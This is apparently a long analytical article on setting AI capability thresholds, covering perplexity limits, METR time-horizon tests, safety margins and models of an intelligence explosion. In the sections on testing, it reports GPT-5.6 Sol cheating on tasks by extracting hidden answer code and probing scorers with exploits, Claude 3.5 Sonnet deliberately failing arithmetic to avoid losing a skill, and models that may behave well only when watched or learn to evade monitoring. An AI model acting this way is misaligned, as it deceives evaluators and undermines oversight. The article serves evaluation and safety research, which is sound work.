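Private code has one advantage as a test set, which is that rivals are unlikely to have trained on it. But outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures. TechCrunch raised this drawback, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relayed it. Microsoft's result doesn't remove the drawback, because Microsoft reported a score for its own model. OpenAI also adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for the change. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually produces fewer, longer tokens, which would make later models look worse than they are. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible,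 partly because OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out text.

A binding perplexity limit would also give developers close to it a reason to cheat by making their models score worse. A company could, for example, keep code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later. An inspector would therefore have to look at the training data and methods as well as the score.

A company can still track its own models. Mowshowitz argues that the first thing to watch is how scores change within one company's family of models, and that those figures are useful even if nobody can compare them with a rival's. But companies would have to agree on a text and a method before the figures could support a common limit.

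### Gains the score misses

The more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without improving its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly better than GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have made most of that progress without reaching it.

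Pretraining has since become important again. The scores improve steeply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, with a smaller contribution from AI. A perplexity limit set today would probably cover more of current progress than one set in 2023 would have covered of progress at that time. But developers can seek gains elsewhere, and a limit on pretraining alone would give them a reason to do so.

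A low perplexity can also go with wrong answers. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, study a simple case in which a model chooses between two answers and is always equally confident. If *a* is the share of questions it answers correctly and *c* is its confidence, then:

log-perplexity = −*a* ln *c* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *c*)

A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always 99 percent confident scores 0.47. A model that is right 85 percent of the time and always 85 percent confident scores 0.42. The less accurate model gets the better score because the formula heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

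The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, also prove that if a model of a common type can copy some very long string of digits confidently, there must be another string that it copies wrongly while its log-perplexity stays close to zero. Perplexity is an average, so one fatal error barely changes it when thousands of other tokens are easy. This matters for dangerous abilities, since success in a long piece of laboratory work may depend on a few difficult steps. The result is weaker evidence against Pachocki's broad trend, because it shows that perplexity can rank two models wrongly but doesn't show that large improvements over several years are meaningless.

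Perplexity also fails Karnofsky's first condition, because no threat model connects a score of 0.7 with a particular harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores, and Pachocki says much the same about the past. The mathematical breakthroughs came when OpenAI moved to a model that scored about 0.76, but many things about the models were improving at once, so, as Mowshowitz notes, the timing does not prove that lower perplexity caused them.

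It is even uncertain how much improvement a step on the scale represents. Some text is impossible to predict perfectly, so log-perplexity cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows where the floor is. A model that improves from 0.8 to 0.7 has removed half of its avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only a fifth if the floor is 0.3. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring large gains in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits could allow larger and larger jumps.

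O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, proposes replacing the perplexity limit with tests of what models do in isolated environments, including whether they complete tasks and respect access restrictions. These tests are much closer to the harms people fear, but they cover only the behaviour testers think to look for. Pachocki's main reason for using perplexity is that the next abilities may be ones nobody is testing for.

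A developer can combine the two approaches by using perplexity to decide when to test and the test results to decide what to do next. Anthropic's 2023 policy used effective compute to schedule its tests. Perplexity has an advantage for this purpose because it reflects improvements in pretraining methods directly, whereas a developer has to estimate their effect to calculate effective compute. The developer would still need a separate trigger for gains from training after pretraining.

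### What would let a developer pass the limit

In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for common standards. The first is that there should be limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if developers align it perfectly. These limits could change as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should pass each capability threshold only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards.

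Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. Perplexity suits the second principle better than the first. No point on a perplexity scale corresponds to human ability, and a model can be better than any programmer at predicting the next token of a program but worse at writing one. Limits defined relative to human ability would need tests that people can also take.

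They would make monitorability the main test for the first threshold, arguing that models have become harder to monitor as their capabilities have grown. This choice fits a general measure like perplexity. If nobody knows which abilities will appear at the next level, it makes sense to require that people can see what a model is doing, since that helps against many dangers. Monitorability doesn't protect against a thief who runs stolen weights on his own computers, so developers would still need strong security.

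Monitorability needs its own threshold, and setting one raises the same difficulties. Suppose testers instruct a model to attempt sabotage 1,000 times, and a monitor catches 950 of them. Someone has to decide whether 95 percent is enough, how many false alarms are tolerable, and whether a model acting on its own aims would be as easy to catch. Testers can also stage only the kinds of sabotage they have thought of.

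*OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's essay did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The second text specifies what the milestone should be about, but not the level a developer must reach or who would check. Altman and Brockman accept that applying any such standard will take some judgement. The trade publication PYMNTS noted that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. His 0.68 to 0.7 range is a forecast of where new abilities will appear. No company can yet break this commitment, because nobody has said what score would require a company to stop or what monitoring result would allow it to continue.

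## Building the tests before they are needed

A developer that promises to stop at a threshold needs a test for that threshold before any model reaches it. Even a finished test takes at least a week or two to run, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, because software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check the scoring. Designing a test takes much longer, and the designers have to plan for models that don't exist yet.

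### From a set of tasks to a decision

Designers begin by choosing tasks that a model could complete only if it had the feared ability, or a large part of it. They need some tasks that current models can complete and some that current models can't. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR relies on this mix to put upper and lower bounds on a model's ability. If a model completes every task, testers learn only the lower bound.

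Skilled people then attempt the same tasks, since a model's score is hard to interpret without theirs. METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the model, asks them to work quickly, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. People who give up don't affect the average, so a task that most people abandon can look shorter than it is.

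The next step is elicitation, in which testers connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and passes the results back to it. They choose and adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model on a separate, larger set. If they used one set for both, they might pick a scaffold that happened to suit the scored tasks. METR runs each task six times, then checks whether the model had a large enough token budget and whether it cheated.

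The last part is a decision rule, which testers should write down before they see any results. It has to specify what score triggers a warning, as well as details such as how to handle broken tasks and whether a success obtained by cheating counts. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic shows why the rule should come first. A team that already knows the score can usually find a plausible reason to exclude a few tasks.

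### What failure can rule out

Showing that a model has an ability requires different tasks from showing that it lacks one. To show that it has the ability, the task should be as close as possible to the real one, and a single success without cheating proves that the model can do it at least sometimes. To rule the ability out, the task should be easier than the real one, so that a model that fails it would almost certainly fail the real one too. The biology questions in Karnofsky's primer are of this easier kind, so a model that answers them well leaves its developer in the grey zone, unable to rule the ability out or confirm it.

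A string of failures rules out less than people tend to assume. If a model fails *n* independent attempts, the highest true success rate still compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is:

highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all 10 attempts at a task, the 95 percent upper limit on its success rate is about 26 percent. A model with that success rate would fail all 10 attempts in about one test out of twenty. The limit falls to about 3 percent if the model fails all of 100 attempts, and to about 1 percent if it fails all of 300.

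Whether a 3 percent success rate is low enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. So if failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker and a single success does the damage, testers need to make many more attempts than an attacker would. They can often do this for software attacks but not for laboratory work, where each attempt by a volunteer may take weeks, although an attacker there can't make many attempts either.

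The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but repeated runs of the same task usually aren't. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Ten runs of a task that a model always fails provide little more information than one run. A test with 10 tasks and 10 runs of each may therefore be closer to 10 independent attempts than to 100.

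Proving that a model is reliable also takes many trials. One success in ten attempts shows, at 95 percent confidence, only that the true success rate is above about 0.5 percent. To show at the same confidence that the rate is at least 99 percent, a model would have to succeed 299 times in a row. METR doesn't report results at 99 percent reliability, partly because doing so would require many more tasks.

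### The time horizon

Separate tests are hard to compare, and developers replace them as models improve. METR's time horizon puts models released years apart on the same scale by measuring how long each task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it with three sets of tasks, ranging from short pieces of software work that take seconds to research problems that take a day.

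For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. It can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which its chance of success is 50 percent), and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the model should complete 80 percent of three-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore three hours.

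The 12-hour horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times also come from people new to the project, and someone who already knew the code could be much quicker.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
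| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR (2026) published the first four values in January with version 1.1 of its task suite. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements. Lee reported the value for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

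Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster recently, but the exact rate depends on the tasks used to measure it. For models released since 2024, METR's older task suite gave a doubling time of 109 days and the newer version 1.1 gave 89 days, though the two suites covered somewhat different sets of models. Switching suites also raised the estimated horizon for GPT-5 by 55 percent and lowered one of the GPT-4 estimates by 57 percent.

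### How early the alarm must sound

A doubling time makes it possible to work out a safety margin. Suppose a developer needs 12 months to build its safeguards and tests its models every three months. In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level the day after a test, so 15 months go by before the safeguards are ready. If ability doubles every *d* months, it grows in that time by:

safety margin = 2^(15 ÷ *d*)

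With a four-month doubling time, the margin is 2^3.75, or about 13, so the alarm has to be set at about one-thirteenth of the dangerous level. With a seven-month doubling time, it can be set at about one-quarter of that level.

| Doubling time | Margin if safeguards take 12 months | Margin if safeguards take 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 months | 13 | 4.8 |
| 89 days | 35 | 8.4 |

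This illustration generously assumes that ability grows steadily, that the developer knows where the danger lies on the same scale, and that the test is accurate and gives its result at once. It also assumes that the developer starts work on the day of the alarm and finishes on time. A sudden jump in ability would use up the margin early.

With a four-month doubling time, preparing half the safeguards in advance reduces the margin in the table from 13 to 4.8, while testing every month instead of every three months reduces it only to about 9.5. A smaller margin also means fewer false alarms, the sceptic's concern. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for growth between tests but left only a factor of 1.5, measured in effective compute, for everything else.

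Measurement error can use up most of a margin this size. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger begins at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work. A 13-fold margin would set the alarm at about 12 hours, which is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. If that model's true horizon was five hours, the developer had 20 months left, but if it was 66 hours, the developer had only five months, less than half the time it needed.

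### Models that outgrow the test

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. Version 1.1 of its suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the older suite. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In the January announcement, it acknowledged that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks. In May, when it added a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

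Tests with a 16-hour ceiling can still support a commitment whose alarm is set at 12 hours, because testers can see a model approaching 12. But once models pass the ceiling, nobody can tell how much of the margin remains.

The June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went worse. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the scoring software would check. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

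| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Each way of scoring shortcuts has a flaw. Counting them all as failures may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for problems it didn't solve. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. If the threshold concerned hacking, the exploits themselves would be evidence of the ability.

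If the alarm were set at 12 hours, the developer could carry on under the first treatment but would have to act under the other two. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. Writing this rule into the commitment in advance would have produced a definite answer, but that answer might still have been wrong, because METR considered none of the three figures robust. METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

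METR has since made its tests harder. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warned that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Faisal relays, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is about two and a half times the old ceiling. The figure depends heavily on how well METR estimated the length of its new tasks.

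Longer tasks cost far more to build. If METR wanted 50 new 32-hour tasks with two successful human attempts at each, those attempts would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost $640,000, not including task design or pay for people who fail. Timing a person on a six-month task also takes at least six months, however much money is available. With a four-month doubling time, the models' horizon would almost triple in that period.

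### Tidy tasks and real work

Most of METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a result that software can score. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the 16-point scale on which METR rated how messy its tasks were. The average for the longer tasks was 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and concludes that it's hard to say what anyone can learn of substance from the graph.

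That goes too far, at least for someone who wants an alarm for dangerous abilities. A model that fails a tidy four-hour task is unlikely to manage a messy one of the same length, so for years a short time horizon was decent evidence that dangerous abilities were absent. The results are harder to interpret when models pass. The November update included tasks that need more judgement, and the models did badly on them. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

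Data from inside AI companies also suggest a large gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that AI agents succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Time horizons extrapolated from general capability scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to the code. Naam cites estimates that an expert could be up to ten times faster, but even a tenfold correction would leave a gap of three or four times.

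OpenAI's own figures are lower for longer tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the company's agents completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of research assignments estimated to take two to four hours and 35 percent of those estimated to take four to eight. That is still far short of finishing half of all week-long tasks. If the danger depends on messy work, a warning threshold based on tidy tasks will be reached too early, by an amount that depends on the kind of work.

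### Weak elicitation and leaked answers

Other errors, most commonly weak elicitation, can make a dangerous model look safe. When METR moved its tests to different software in 2026, it compared five models on the same tasks under the old and new software. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 did significantly better under the old software. The estimate for o3 was 94 minutes under the old software and 78 under the new.

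Testers can try several scaffolds, give the model more time and tokens, and ask the developer for help. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide and a "railfree" version of the model. But users will keep looking for better methods long after the test ends, and a developer that would have to pause after a high score has little reason to help testers get one. A cautious tester therefore adds a further margin for undiscovered improvements, though nobody knows how large that margin should be.

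Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. A model may have seen a task during training, or it may find the answer during the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Training on similar tasks can also raise scores. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the older suite had only 14 tasks in the range that then mattered most, so one or two extra successes would raise the horizon noticeably. Many of those tasks were cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises, which companies train models to do anyway. Some of the gain from such training is real skill, but it may not carry over to other work.

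Keeping the tasks secret helps. When METR tests an open model on its private tasks, it looks for a hosting company that won't keep any data. Testers can also fix a leak and run the task again, although a capable model may find another. METR thinks the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a blunter warning might help. But a model that obeys the warning has shown only that it can avoid cheating when told to.

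### Models that hold back, or know they are being tested

A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an AI safety group, reported in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. The setup was artificial, so while the result shows that a model can sandbag when given a reason, it provides little evidence of how often models do so unprompted. Still, sandbagging would be especially damaging to a threshold commitment, because developers treat a low score as permission to continue.

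The main remedy is more training. If a model is hiding an ability, a little training on correct answers will often bring it out. Testers don't have correct answers for problems that no expert has solved. They can use reinforcement learning instead, but that works by rewarding successes, so there is nothing to reward if the model never makes a real attempt. Testers can also look for odd patterns, such as a model failing easy tasks but passing harder ones of the same kind, though a model that held back consistently would not show this pattern.

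A model has to recognise a test to hold back only when it matters. If the model tries its best anyway, recognising the test has little effect on a measurement of its ability. Recognition is a much bigger problem for tests of behaviour, such as whether the model respects access restrictions, because a model might behave well only while it thinks someone is checking.

The evidence on whether GPT-5.6 Sol recognizes tests is hard to interpret. METR saw the model show substantial awareness of its situation and reason about the test environment. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports Apollo Research's finding that the model said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Counting such remarks can't show whether the model has become worse at noticing tests or notices them just as often and no longer writes it down.

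Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real use, but a test that involves a bioweapon or a stolen password is hard to disguise. They can also watch models during ordinary internal work, where there is no test to recognise. OpenAI does this, and METR was reassured by the incidents OpenAI had found, because a company able to catch cheating and concealment would probably catch worse tendencies too. That is true only if the worse tendencies are as easy to see. METR would be more worried if monitoring found much less misbehaviour in future models, because they might have learned to evade it. METR does not think a normal test before release can show whether models are behaving better or hiding their misbehaviour, since that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

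## Why the ability to speed up AI research is a special trigger

In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (January 2024), Lukas Finnveden listed projects that might help the world cope with extremely fast technological change. Forethought is a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. One idea was an international norm against starting an "intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI drives its own progress to extreme speed) unless most other nations agree or someone else has already started one. Another was a worldwide speed limit, perhaps five times the 2023 pace of economic and technological growth.

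Neither idea would work unless countries could check that their rivals were slowing down too. Finnveden thought the best schemes for this would probably combine capability evaluations with commitments about what to do at each level. He added that it "seems especially good to develop evaluations for AI speeding up ML R&D" (machine-learning research and development).

He gave no reasons for that remark, but his proposals suggest one. Nobody can enforce a rule against starting an intelligence explosion without a way to detect its start. There are other reasons to give this ability its own threshold, some much stronger than others.

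### Reasons that depend on the size of the speed-up

A model that speeds up AI research brings forward every danger that comes from better AI, including the danger of a model that can coach a novice through making a biological weapon. It also leaves less time to prepare. If a safeguard takes 12 months to build and AI research runs at three times today's pace, models will improve as much before the safeguard is ready as they would in 36 months at today's pace.

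If AI research triples its pace, the safety margins calculated earlier become unworkable. When ability doubled every four months, a safeguard that takes 12 months to build needed an alarm at about 1/13 of the dangerous level. With ability doubling every 40 days, the alarm has to go off at about 1/2,400 of that level. For a danger that begins at a time horizon of 160 hours, the alarm would have to go off at a time horizon of four minutes, roughly what METR measured for GPT-4. Hardly anyone would agree to act on an alarm that early, so a developer would need to build most of the safeguard before the speed-up began.

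Governments would also have less time to respond, and legislatures can't speed up their work as easily as engineers can. If AI progress became three times as fast, a law that takes two years to pass would come into force after six years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

Both arguments weaken as the speed-up shrinks. If research runs 20 percent faster, the 12 months needed for the safeguard bring 14.4 months' worth of progress at the normal pace, and the margin rises from 13 to about 23. A developer could handle that by setting its alarms somewhat earlier.

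The arguments also assume that faster AI research makes models better at everything. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues think a near-term speed-up is more likely in "narrow" tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). If they are right, models might reach the thresholds for hacking early but not the threshold for coaching a novice through laboratory work.

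### Reasons that hold even for a small speed-up

A company can keep a dangerous chatbot away from malicious customers by not releasing it. But a model that is good at AI research is useful to the company as soon as it works, even if it is never released. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them, so a rule that applies only at release would come too late. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems. These systems would be working inside the company, so outsiders might not know that a threshold was close.

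Faster research also has no obvious victims, and for a while it just looks like good business, so a threshold for it can prompt action before an accident happens. But the ability to do AI research is an early warning only for dangers that are still some way off. Anthropic, for example, switched on its stronger safeguards against weapons misuse in May 2025, well before it reported that AI was doing a large share of its research.

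Developers are also unusually well placed to test whether AI speeds up AI research. A bioweapons test requires outside experts and safe substitutes for experiments that are too dangerous to run. For AI research, the company already has the experts, the computers and years of records from real projects, so it can observe the work directly instead of simulating it. But outsiders have little of this information, and the company measuring the ability also profits from it. Anthropic's staff felt pressure to find that their models fell short of a threshold, and a threshold that could stop the company from using the models that most speed up its research would create at least as much pressure.

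Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that a White House national security memorandum and the EU AI Act both treat AI's ability to speed up AI research as a key concern. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) cites a red line proposed by an international group of scientists in 2024, that no AI system should improve AI without human approval.

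### A model of the feedback

The size of the speed-up depends partly on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier or harder to find. Economists describe this with a short equation:

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − *b*) × *E*^*a*

*S* is the level of AI software. Cunningham and colleagues define it by the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, so *S* doubles when that computation halves. By one measure, based on reaching the pretraining loss of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, *S* rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The left side of the equation, d*S*/d*t*, is the speed at which *S* improves.

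*E* is research effort, and *a* sets how much extra effort helps. If *a* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of improvement, but *a* is lower if the extra researchers mostly duplicate one another's work. *b* sets how much harder new improvements become to find as software gets better. If *b* is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year, and if *b* is positive, that percentage falls as the team uses up the easy ideas.

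In most fields *b* is well above 0. From agriculture to semiconductors, as Cunningham and colleagues note, steady progress has required more and more research effort. AI could change this by supplying the effort itself. With better software, the same chips can run more AI researchers, or better ones. If *E* grows in proportion to *S*, the equation becomes:

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 + *a* − *b*)

Dividing by *S* gives the growth rate, *S*^(*a* − *b*). If *a* exceeds *b*, the growth rate rises as the software improves, even without new people or chips. If *a* is smaller than *b*, the software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls. The table uses an illustrative six months for the first doubling after automation.

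| *a* − *b* | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 121 months |
| 0 | The same | 60 months |
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 35 months |
| 0.5 | 29% shorter | 20 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, so a small difference between *a* and *b* can determine whether governments have ten years or less than three to respond.

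Taken literally, the equation implies that software becomes infinitely good within a finite time whenever *a* exceeds *b*. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that this would not happen in a real process, because growth can become infinite only if the time between generations of AI shrinks towards zero, however large the gain from each generation. If a developer needs at least three months to train each new model, it can produce at most eight generations in two years. Eight large improvements in that time could still be too many for anyone to manage safely.

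### What fixed computing power does

AI cannot supply every kind of research effort. Researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power, and better software doesn't create more chips. One way to include this is to divide effort into research labour, *N*, and computing power for experiments, *X*:

*E* = *N*^*w* × *X*^(1 − *w*)

Here *w* is the weight of labour. If AI makes *N* grow with *S* while *X* stays fixed, effort grows only as fast as *S*^*w*, so growth accelerates only if *a* × *w* exceeds *b*. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4. If only labour mattered (*w* = 1), growth would accelerate. If labour and experiments matter equally (*w* = 0.5), *a* × *w* is 0.3, and each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the one before.

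Companies also keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose a company's research staff and its computing power for experiments both grew at a rate *g* before automation. With the same values for *a*, *b* and *w*, software would have grown at a steady rate of 1.5*g*. After automation, its growth would settle at 3*g* for as long as computing power kept growing at rate *g*. Even if a shortage of chips prevented an explosion, software could therefore still progress twice as fast as before.

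This formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. If it can't, AI speeds up research much less. For example, if researchers spend half of a project thinking and coding and the other half waiting for experiments to finish, an AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would only halve the project's length.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. As algorithms improve, a fixed stock of chips can therefore run more experiments. If the number of experiments grows in proportion to *S*, total effort does too, and progress again accelerates whenever *a* exceeds *b*.

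This reply works only if researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they have to test ideas at the largest scale their chips allow, they can't run more of those experiments without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that scale matters. Gundlach's team found that better pretraining methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but by only 1.5 at small scale. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would bring no benefit until the developer had more chips.

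Experiments use a lot of computing power. By one estimate, they took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10 percent. But nobody knows how well extra labour can replace them. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing in 2025 for Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, argued that settling the debate would take experiments on this question. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked for an answer in changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive.

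A company could settle much of this by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing what they achieve. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in the experiment. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

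Eth and Davidson conclude that a software-driven explosion is plausible even if nobody adds hardware after AI can do all the research. They expect bottlenecks to slow progress but not necessarily to stop the acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic route, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research, so the software feedback doesn't have to be as strong.

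Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists including Whitfill and Wu, roughly estimated the software feedback alone. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold improvement in software efficiency is worth about 15 ECI points. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which puts *a* ÷ *b* at about the boundary value of 1. On these figures, progress would accelerate without growth in staff or computing power only if each extra ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent.

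They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. In the model, a 1 percent improvement in software currently adds about 0.6 percent to research effort, but the feedback needs 1 percent to sustain itself.

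The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would be worth only about 4 percent. But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and they believe the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight would be worth about 19 percent, which is above the threshold.

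The threshold is just as uncertain, because researchers disagree about how fast software has been improving. The table shows the calculation for four estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, under the same assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | *a* ÷ *b* | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, at the largest scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
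| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all methods) | 1.1 | 14% |
| 10-fold (all methods, highest estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, 9 percent is already enough. But the requirement would be higher if total research effort were growing much faster than threefold a year. It may be, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The finding that the feedback is still too weak is therefore a best guess that better data could easily overturn.

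Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the work it is good at, then progress slows because the other parts hold it back. For example, if the low-level code that runs a model on its chips is already 50 percent efficient, perfecting it can only double the efficiency. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

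On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a more urgent warning, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. According to HotNews.ro's summary of The Guardian's report (*„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*), they consider automated AI research the most likely cause because AI already helps to improve AI and developers can put an improved system to work quickly.

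Their central argument is that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the mere thousands who work on frontier AI today, because a company can run many copies of an AI system at once. Under the model above, with *a* at 0.6, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress 63 times as fast if labour were all that mattered. If experiments mattered equally and computing power stayed fixed, progress would be eight times as fast. In both cases the pace would then change as the software improved. If the researchers had to spend half their time waiting for experiments, even a million copies could at most double the speed.

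The published summary says "preliminary evidence" suggests the feedback could overcome such obstacles. The evidence that AI research is being automated includes Anthropic's report that in August 2026, AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. That share doesn't directly measure how much faster the research goes. If people spent all the time they saved on the other 74 percent, Anthropic would get through its research only about a third faster.

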